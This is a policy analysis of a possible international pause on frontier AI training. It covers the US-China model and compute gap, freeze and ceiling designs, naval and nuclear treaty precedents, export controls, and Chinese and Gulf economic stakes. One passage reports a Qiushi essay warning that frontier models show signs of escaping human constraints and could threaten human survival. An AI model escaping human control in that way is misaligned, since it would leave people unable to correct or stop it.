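Many Americans are warier of the AI boom than President Trump is. Garekar reports that in September 2026, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, lawmakers were under growing pressure to act because public opinion was souring on AI and data centers. According to Superville and Tang, people in both parties worried about farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills, and many communities were trying to block data centers. Politicians from both parties were distancing themselves from the projects, while Trump kept supporting them. Former President Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue.

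Local opposition is only weak evidence of support for a pause. A town can reject a data center to protect its water supply without caring whether a company trains the same model in the next state. But the opposition suggests that many people would not miss the construction. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes investment that lifts the national economy while provoking heated opposition.

Public caution might still not be enough to bring the United States into a pause. A treaty would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate as a defense pact with Taiwan, so its supporters would have to win over senators who share Johnson's worry about China. An executive agreement would avoid that vote, but China might give up less in return because the next president could withdraw.

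## Would a freeze lock in the leading country's advantage?

A freeze in place would preserve the US lead in the best AI models, which was probably between four and eight months in mid-2026. A common ceiling would let China close that gap, perhaps within a year. Neither would remove the much larger US lead in chips. A government's preference between the two designs should depend mostly on whether it expects the gap to widen or narrow without a pause, and the evidence on that is mixed.

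### Four kinds of lead

A country can lead by having the best model, the most compute, the best knowledge of how to build the next model, or the widest use of AI across its economy. A pause on training directly limits only the first of these advantages.

Researchers often measure a lead in AI models by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models on cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so success on hard tasks counts for more. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a gap of six months.

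Moonshot released a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, using an Epoch AI index that works much like CAISI's. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months on the same index between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

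The gap looks smaller in percentage terms. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 percent in June, down from a range of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. A small percentage gap can still be a large difference, especially on a test with a maximum score. If two models score 95 and 98 out of 100, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

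The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 is among the best models at writing efficient code for AI chips, according to scaling01. It did much worse in the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. For a pause meant to prevent AI cyberattacks, the gap in cyber capabilities matters more than the average gap across all subjects.

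All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and the strongest ones may still be unreleased. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, about three and a half months before the company launched Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version of that model. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up. But scaling01 suspects that US companies were holding back their best work. A freeze in place would need a rule on whether companies may release models they had already finished, because those releases could widen the gap the day after the freeze began.

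The US lead in compute is much larger. In October, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year over that period. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is about 20 months behind. The Chinese figure is uncertain because smuggled chips may make up a third of the country's total.

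Research knowledge is harder to measure because companies keep their best methods secret. The public evidence is mixed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the AI Index counted 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones, while China produced 41 percent of the top papers. US patents still receive more than half of all citations from later patents, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

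It is unclear which country uses AI more widely. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor measure of usage, because people can download many of the best Chinese models for free. CIW reports that China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. That may help it use AI in factories, but most industrial robots do not run on frontier AI.

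### A six-month lead under three designs

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and without a pause each country's best model improves by one point a month. The leader starts at 24 points and the follower at 18.

| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Freeze in place | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Common ceiling at the leader's starting level | 24 | 24 | 0 |
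| Compute cap, both at half their old pace | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Compute cap, follower keeps its full pace | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Compute cap, follower at a quarter of its old pace | 30 | 21 | 9 |

A freeze in place keeps the gap at 6 points, as racing does, but the follower has to wait much longer for the leader's latest capabilities. That wait is six months without a pause and would be ten and a half years under a ten-year freeze.

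Under a common ceiling, the follower reaches 24 points after six months if it keeps its pace, but it might not. The usual estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A forecast of the latter by scaling01 is less favorable to China, with Chinese models matching Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. A pause might also slow the follower by depriving it of newer US models to learn from.

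A common ceiling would equalize only countries' best models. A leading country with seven times as much compute as a rival could still run about seven times as many copies of a model that needs the same amount of compute, which would matter for economic output and cyberwarfare.

Better data and algorithms would still raise capabilities under a compute cap, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In the example, the leader uses these improvements to keep advancing at half its old pace. If the follower also slows to half pace, the gap stays at 6 points but now takes the follower 12 months to cover. If the follower's training runs are still well below the cap, it can keep adding compute and catch up within a year. But if the leader finds better methods and keeps them secret, the gap can widen.

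The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines a freeze in place with a ceiling, because companies could keep running models that already exceed its training limit. It would work much like a freeze for the United States and China, which both have such models, but it would hold a European developer still hoping to catch up well below their level.

### When would each side prefer a pause?

Wagman (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side fears stopping while the other continues. Even if everyone obeys the training limits, the leader also worries that the pause may give the follower time to build its own chips. Suppose the leader has 700 chips, the follower has 100, and both stocks double every year. After three years without a pause, the leader has 5,600 chips and the follower has 800. If a three-year pause holds the leader at 700 while the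 follower keeps doubling, the follower is ahead by 800 to 700 when training resumes.

The worry that a follower could catch up during a freeze is reasonable only if the follower can expand its chip production quickly and the treaty allows it to. China's prospects of expanding quickly look poor for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. These comparisons assume that Nvidia keeps growing, but a pause could end that growth. Monitored limits on chip production in both countries would remove most of the danger that China catches up. A leader that expected to lose its advantage without a freeze might also want one to preserve its lead.

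A follower that fears a freeze would make it permanently inferior might still prefer one if the gap would otherwise widen. In the six-month example, suppose AI begins to automate AI research and the leader's pace doubles while the follower's stays the same. After a year, the leader is at 48 points and the follower at 30, a gap of 18 points. A freeze would have kept the gap at 6. The follower would reject a freeze if it expected to copy the leader's advances quickly or solve its chip shortage, or if it thought the leader would keep training in secret.

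A freeze in place helps the follower if the gap would otherwise have widened, and the leader if it would have narrowed. Two governments that believed the same forecast and cared only about their relative position therefore could not both prefer one. Both would refuse if each expected to gain ground, but both could accept if each expected to lose ground, or if they worried more about AI itself than about each other.

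Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. The Decoder reports a British government estimate that open models, which include the best Chinese ones, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind because of export controls, better US chips and a crackdown on copying from US models. Anthropic's models were also improving faster on Epoch AI's index than those of Moonshot or Z.ai, according to scaling01.

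Wagman proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. This would work somewhat like a common ceiling, because the leader would probably reach the warning signs first and have to slow or pause, while the follower could continue until it reached them too. That makes the proposal more attractive to China than a freeze in place, and harder for Washington to accept.

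How a pause ends also affects who gains from it. Finke notes that developers can prepare for a known end date, and the country with more chips could pull further ahead as soon as training resumes. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organization would work out conditions for raising the limit. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months' notice of the leader's withdrawal might not be enough for a country six months behind.

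### The 1922 naval ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a rising power may accept an inferior position for a time. The treaty capped each country's battleships and battlecruisers at a total of 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. The members scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to build new ones for ten years. The ratios largely reflected existing fleets, so the treaty resembled a freeze.

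Japan's negotiators wanted 70 percent of the American total, which their naval planners considered the minimum for defending Japan's home waters. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's instructions and knew Japan would give way. Japan settled for 60 percent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also thought his country could not afford a race against a much larger economy. The navy already took almost a third of the national budget. Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with far less than 60 percent of the American fleet.

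The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead, much as AI companies under a compute cap would compete on algorithms. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships and gave Japan about 70 percent in several classes. Japanese nationalists still considered it a humiliation. One of them shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi later that year, and Hamaguchi died of the wound in 1931.

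In 1934 Japan asked for a "common upper limit", under which every major navy could build to the same total. The United States and Britain refused because they had to defend several oceans, and equal fleets would have left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty's limit of 35,000.

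The unequal limits lasted almost 15 years. Japan first accepted them because it expected to do worse in a race, and a freeze might attract China for the same reason. Japan left partly because of the ratios, but also because its army had seized Manchuria in 1931 and officers who had always opposed the treaty had gained control of the navy. AI is also much harder to monitor than battleships were. A large training run takes months and happens inside a building, while battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could often observe, so other countries had time to respond to a violation.

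### The nuclear treaty's two classes of state

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In exchange, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

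About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Finke attributes their willingness to accept intrusive inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war threatened everyone. Most members also benefited because the treaty made their neighbors less likely to build a bomb. Some, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection as well. A country asked to accept a permanent disadvantage in AI would probably want comparable benefits.

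The division has also caused lasting resentment. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, never joined and built its own weapons. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built theirs. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have not disarmed, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. An AI pause that also bound the leading countries would be fairer in that respect, even if it left them ahead.

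The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence about whether China would accept second place. China was one of the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, and it still waited until 1992 to join. A freeze in place would give both the United States and China a similar privilege, so the nuclear precedent is more useful for predicting how other countries would react. It is also easier to tell whether a country has exploded a nuclear bomb than to decide which AI systems count as frontier.

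An AI agreement could avoid dividing countries by a cutoff date. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only states with certified AI regulation import the most advanced chips. Any country could qualify later by accepting the rules. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. This concentration would make it easier to deny chips to a country that refused the rules, but would also leave countries that accepted them dependent on a handful of suppliers.

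## Would China lose or gain from a pause?

A pause might cost China between 0.02 and 0.5 percent of GDP a year in hardware income, depending on how strict it was. Taiwan and South Korea would lose a much larger share. China might even gain ground on the United States, because US export controls could otherwise slow its AI companies while their American rivals kept advancing. But China would lose ground if its own chips were about to catch up. Chinese officials want international rules for AI, and the Communist Party's theory journal has warned that AI could threaten human survival, but the government has not agreed to stop training.

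### Exports, model developers and data centers

China exported $177.28 billion of chips in the first half of 2026, 96.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 1H26 IC exports jump 96% on AI hardware demand* (2026). Exports of computers and their parts rose by more than 41 percent to over $138 billion, according to Jiang's *Global AI boom sees China’s chip exports nearly double in first half* (2026). Both grew faster later in the year, so together they could reach about $700 billion for 2026, or 3.5 percent of China's GDP of roughly $20 trillion.

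The formula L = x · v · f · d gives a rough estimate of the loss. The low case assumes that half of these exports depend on AI, and the high case assumes that all of them do. The other values are the same as for Taiwan.

| | China, low | China, high |
|---|---|---|
| x (AI hardware exports / GDP) | 0.0175 | 0.035 |
| v (domestic value-added share) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| f · d (share of demand removed) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
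| Yearly loss, L | 0.02% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP |
| First-year loss if purchases fall by two thirds | 0.4% of GDP | 1.2% of GDP |

In the high case, China would lose about $100 billion a year. South Korea would lose a similar amount, but China has 1.4 billion people, so its loss would be about $70 per person.

The growth in China's chip exports comes almost entirely from higher prices. In the first 11 months of 2026, the value of these exports rose by 112.1 percent and the volume by only 3.1 percent, according to AsiaOne's *China's $1.5t trade surplus raises stakes for Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The average price therefore roughly doubled (2.121 / 1.031 = 2.06), and a pause could reverse much of that increase. But China would lose less from a fall in prices than South Korea. Some of the exported chips come from Samsung and SK hynix plants in China, so part of the windfall goes to South Korean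 shareholders. China also bought more AI hardware than it sold in 2025, so lower prices would save its data centers and electronics makers money.

Lost exports would still come at a bad time. Chinese consumers are spending little, the property market is slumping, and domestic car sales fell 23.1 percent in the year to November. Exports have kept the economy on course for its growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent. The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026) quotes analysts at the Australian bank Macquarie, who wrote that the outlook for exports "depends on how long the AI boom will last".

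A pause would barely affect some exports that China's government links to AI, such as industrial robots and 3D printers, because few of these machines need a frontier model. According to Xinhua's *Innovation, industrial strength drive surge in China's AI product exports* (2026), commerce ministry official He Shaojun used both to illustrate the surge in "AI-related exports", with robot exports up 18.6 percent in the first half of the year and 3D printer exports up 109.3 percent.

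China's model developers have much less income at stake than their US rivals, partly because they give their best models away. The commentator Zhou Li (2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that renting Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.3 costs far less than renting comparable US models, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Low prices have brought in many users. Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, have used Chinese models more than American ones every week since February, according to Zhang Xiaoru (2026) in Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*. A pause would let the developers keep these customers, since no better US model would be released. Investors who paid for future models would lose more than the developers.

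China's spending on data centers is harder to estimate. China has received about a seventh as much new AI compute as the United States since 2022. If its spending is also about a seventh of the US total of $840 billion a year, it comes to about $120 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Each dollar of canceled server spending would probably cost China more than it would cost the United States, because export controls have pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei. But China is short of AI chips, so companies running existing models would probably take many of the chips that developers no longer needed for training.

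### Spreading AI or reaching superintelligence first

A country that mainly wants to use AI in its factories, hospitals and offices can keep gaining from it during a pause, as more businesses adopt existing models. Suppose businesses that produce 20 percent of a country's output use AI, and it makes them 5 percent more productive. That raises the country's output by 1 percent. During a two-year pause, AI spreads to businesses producing 40 percent of output, and the gain rises to 2 percent. Without the pause, better models would have made those businesses 6 percent more productive, for a gain of 2.4 percent. At the end of the two years, the pause is costing the country about 0.4 percent of its income, but its gain from AI has still doubled.

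A country trying to build superintelligence first would get much less from those two years. It would get the main benefit only if it succeeded before everyone else, and a pause would stop it from trying. It could sell the models it had built along the way, but they would be worth far less than the advantage it wanted.

China's published economic plans mostly focus on using AI across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" program that call for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines set no target date for superintelligence. Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said in November 2026 that they would deepen the program through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

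Other evidence suggests that China is in a race. The government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the AI Plus guidelines also call for stronger basic models. Some companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is human-level general AI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Public plans also include little about military projects. China's economic policy seems to depend less on winning a race than American rhetoric does, but China still seems to be in one.

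China's AI Plus strategy of spreading AI still needs chips to run the models. China has about four times as many people as the United States but a seventh as much new compute, or roughly one thirtieth as much per person. A treaty that limited only training would leave AI Plus largely intact, but one that froze each country's stock of chips would hold it back badly.

### How US export controls work

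The controls began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department required licenses to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover chips made in other countries with American technology, so the US can block sales by a Taiwanese factory. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections to other chips, and a year later the department extended the rules to those versions. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

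Since then, policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. A May 2026 memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

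Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, because the rules covered where a chip went more clearly than who used it remotely. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused it of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

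A rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this route. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, says it wants to treat remote access more like physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

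The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the pace assumed earlier for the draft treaty's chip limit, that many could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in six to seven weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute in one place for useful work, but not enough to train a new frontier model.

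Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Sellers also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies operating there. The rule could incidentally help with a pause, because data centers will have to find out which companies use their chips, which treaty inspectors would also need to know.

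### Reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, since Moonshot could keep some access through licenses or by renting computing power below the threshold.

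Z.AI has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on US companies' better defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Z.AI has partly worked around its shortage of compute with GLM-5.4, released on November 23, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

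### How the controls change the value of a pause

The less progress China would make without a pause, the less it gives up by joining one. Suppose the best US model starts 6 points ahead and improves by 12 points a year, while each major Chinese release adds 6 points. With two releases a year, China stays 6 points behind. With one, the gap grows. If better domestic chips let China improve by 15 points a year, the gap shrinks. The table shows the effect in each case of a two-year freeze in place, which holds the gap at 6.

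| What would happen without a pause | Chinese progress given up | US lead after two years without a pause | Effect of the freeze on China's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls cut China to one release a year | 12 points | 18 points | Gains 12 |
| China keeps up two releases a year | 24 points | 6 points | No change |
| Domestic chips speed China up | 30 points | 0 points | Loses 6 |

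If Chinese leaders consider only the first and third cases and care only about relative position, they should prefer the freeze unless they think a chip breakthrough is at least twice as likely as continued delays. At those odds, the one-third chance of continued delays, in which the freeze gains China 12 points, balances the two-thirds chance of a breakthrough, in which it loses China 6. Leaders who also value China's own progress would need a higher chance of continued delays to prefer the freeze.

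Zhou is more optimistic about China's prospects without a pause. He argues that China is catching up faster, and points out that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. He also reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI computing. If that is right, China would gain ground over time because it can build power plants and transmission lines quickly, so it would lose more from a pause. But Chinese developers still seem to be short of chips, even if electricity is what limits their American rivals. Moonshot's worries suggest this, as do Huawei's small share of world output and US plans, reported by AsiaOne, to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment.

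Tighter controls make a freeze more attractive to China by worsening its prospects without one. But they also give China more reason to suspect that an American offer to pause is another way to hold it back, and they encourage it to develop domestic chips, which would make a later freeze less attractive.

### What Chinese officials have said

The planning agency promised at a November 3 news conference to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China does not yet have a national law devoted to AI. Officials also plan safety standards covering AI systems from development through deployment but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Sina reported the same day that officials said all countries must face AI's safety problems together and should work jointly on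 standards. They also promised to deepen AI Plus at the same news conference, so the agency evidently sees safety rules as compatible with rapid adoption.

In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026). The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and that it might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

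The measures proposed in *Qiushi* are much milder than its account of the problem would suggest. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, calls for red lines, early-warning systems and human control. It also supports giving industry room to experiment, rejects a single regulatory model for all countries, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Neither article proposes a limit on training.

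China's foreign ministry has answered Amodei twice. In September, after he published an essay calling for both a slowdown and continued chip controls, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run newspaper Global Times also dismissed the essay. The ministry was friendlier on December 8, after Amodei had backed a verifiable global pause. Spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus to keep AI safe and under control, The News International reports. She also said that governments must judge the right level of regulation, but she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

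None of these statements commits China to a halt. A government can support global governance while training ever larger models, as long as it accepts some rules about testing or misuse. To agree to a pause, China would have to name a limit, say when the limit would take effect, and let someone check that it was complying.

China and the United States have agreed on steps smaller than a pause. At their Washington summit in September, Xi and Trump set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and agreed to hold talks in November on AI risks and benefits, according to China Central Television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The program compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, since Washington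 and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of agreeing to the hotline, though they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

### What China might ask for

Chinese officials have not published terms for joining a pause, but their complaints suggest some, most obviously relief from export controls. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of using unilateral controls to split the AI supply chain and of building exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. China could hardly accept a treaty that limited its models while the United States kept restricting its access to chips for the same stated reason, fear of what advanced AI might do.

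Beijing would probably also insist on equal limits, so it would accept a common ceiling more easily than a freeze at current levels. But governments could disagree about what should be equal. The same training limit for everyone would leave the United States with seven times as much compute as China for running models. Equal chip stocks would require China to expand its stock or the United States to reduce its own, and equal compute per person would give China about four times the American total. Washington would almost certainly reject the last two.

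Inspections would be delicate for China because up to a third of its AI compute may come from smuggled chips, and declaring them honestly would expose the companies that bought them to US penalties. China might therefore want an amnesty for chips already in the country. It would probably also insist that inspectors be international rather than American, and that they have the same access to US sites. China has accepted intrusive inspections before. It has hosted hundreds under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules also apply to the United States.

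The US objection to easing export controls on China is that it would strengthen a rival. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. A pause would not remove this worry, because chips bought for permitted uses can train models after the pause ends.

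Some forms of export-control relief are easier to reverse than others. Chipmaking machines can produce chips for many years after delivery, and an imported AI chip works for several years, but a data center in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer's remote access the same day. Licenses for remote access would therefore be the safest concession for Washington, especially if inspectors could check that customers were only running existing models. They would also be worth the least to Beijing, because the United States could revoke them in any dispute.

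## What have the Gulf states staked on continued AI growth?

The Gulf states have spent far less on AI than they have announced, so a pause now would cost them much less than the announced totals. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most at stake, because it owns shares in several frontier developers and is building one of the largest data center projects outside the United States. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have big plans but have invested less so far. All three rely on American chips and American protection, so they would find it hard to defy a pause that Washington supported.

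### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's richest emirate, invests in AI mainly through MGX, which it set up with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. On November 19 its Anthropic shares were worth about $20 billion more than it had paid for them, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). MGX also co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI, but those totals include other investors' money. In 2024 a Mubadala unit also bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

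MGX's first fund has $49 billion in commitments, which are promises to pay when MGX finds an investment. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that much of this money came from outside investors. They would therefore share any losses. Other sums are only under discussion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says Gulf funds were reportedly considering a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November.

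The Gulf states' largest domestic project is G42's UAE–US AI Campus, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished the first 200 megawatts and that testing is starting. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity and, at the first phase's average cost per megawatt, represent about $6 billion.

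The UAE also has a lot of AI infrastructure abroad. MGX and its partners own Aligned, an American data center company, and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025. The PIF now owns 51 percent of Humain, and the oil company Aramco owns 49 percent. Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing assets. TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a state infrastructure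 fund has agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million more. Humain also holds a stake in the frontier developer xAI, in which it invested $3 billion early in 2026.

Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so the target would cost $90 billion to $150 billion. Aramco's cash and the new loans would cover 2 to 4 percent of that. Partners and customers will presumably pay for much of the rest, but the known contracts are small. One with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed US customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

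### Qatar

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined a funding round for Anthropic in 2025 and an earlier one for xAI. Qatar's AI company, Qai, has a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, and the government has a separate $2.5 billion national fund, according to Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*. The $20 billion is the planned total for both partners, so Qatar's share is smaller.

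CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the three countries had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments by early 2026. That is more than their combined annual GDP. It is the largest figure in circulation but also the least useful, because it probably includes a good deal that has nothing to do with AI, as the investment deals they announced during President Trump's 2025 visit also counted aircraft and weapons.

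### Shares, working data centers and empty sites

In a pause, shares in AI developers would lose value first. Suppose, for illustration, that MGX paid $10 billion for Anthropic shares now worth $30 billion. If their value halved to $15 billion, MGX's gain would shrink from $20 billion to $5 billion. MGX has invested in three rival developers, which protects it if one of them beats the others but not if a treaty stops all three.

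A data center that can serve users would keep earning money during a pause. Soliman argues that the Gulf is especially well placed for inference because it is close to South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The difference matters for voice calls and robots but hardly matters for an AI agent that works for an hour. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, already presents AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). But a pause could lower the price of those services. If American companies switched their idle training chips to inference, as in the earlier example, the supply of inference would rise by two thirds, and Gulf data centers would have to compete with it.

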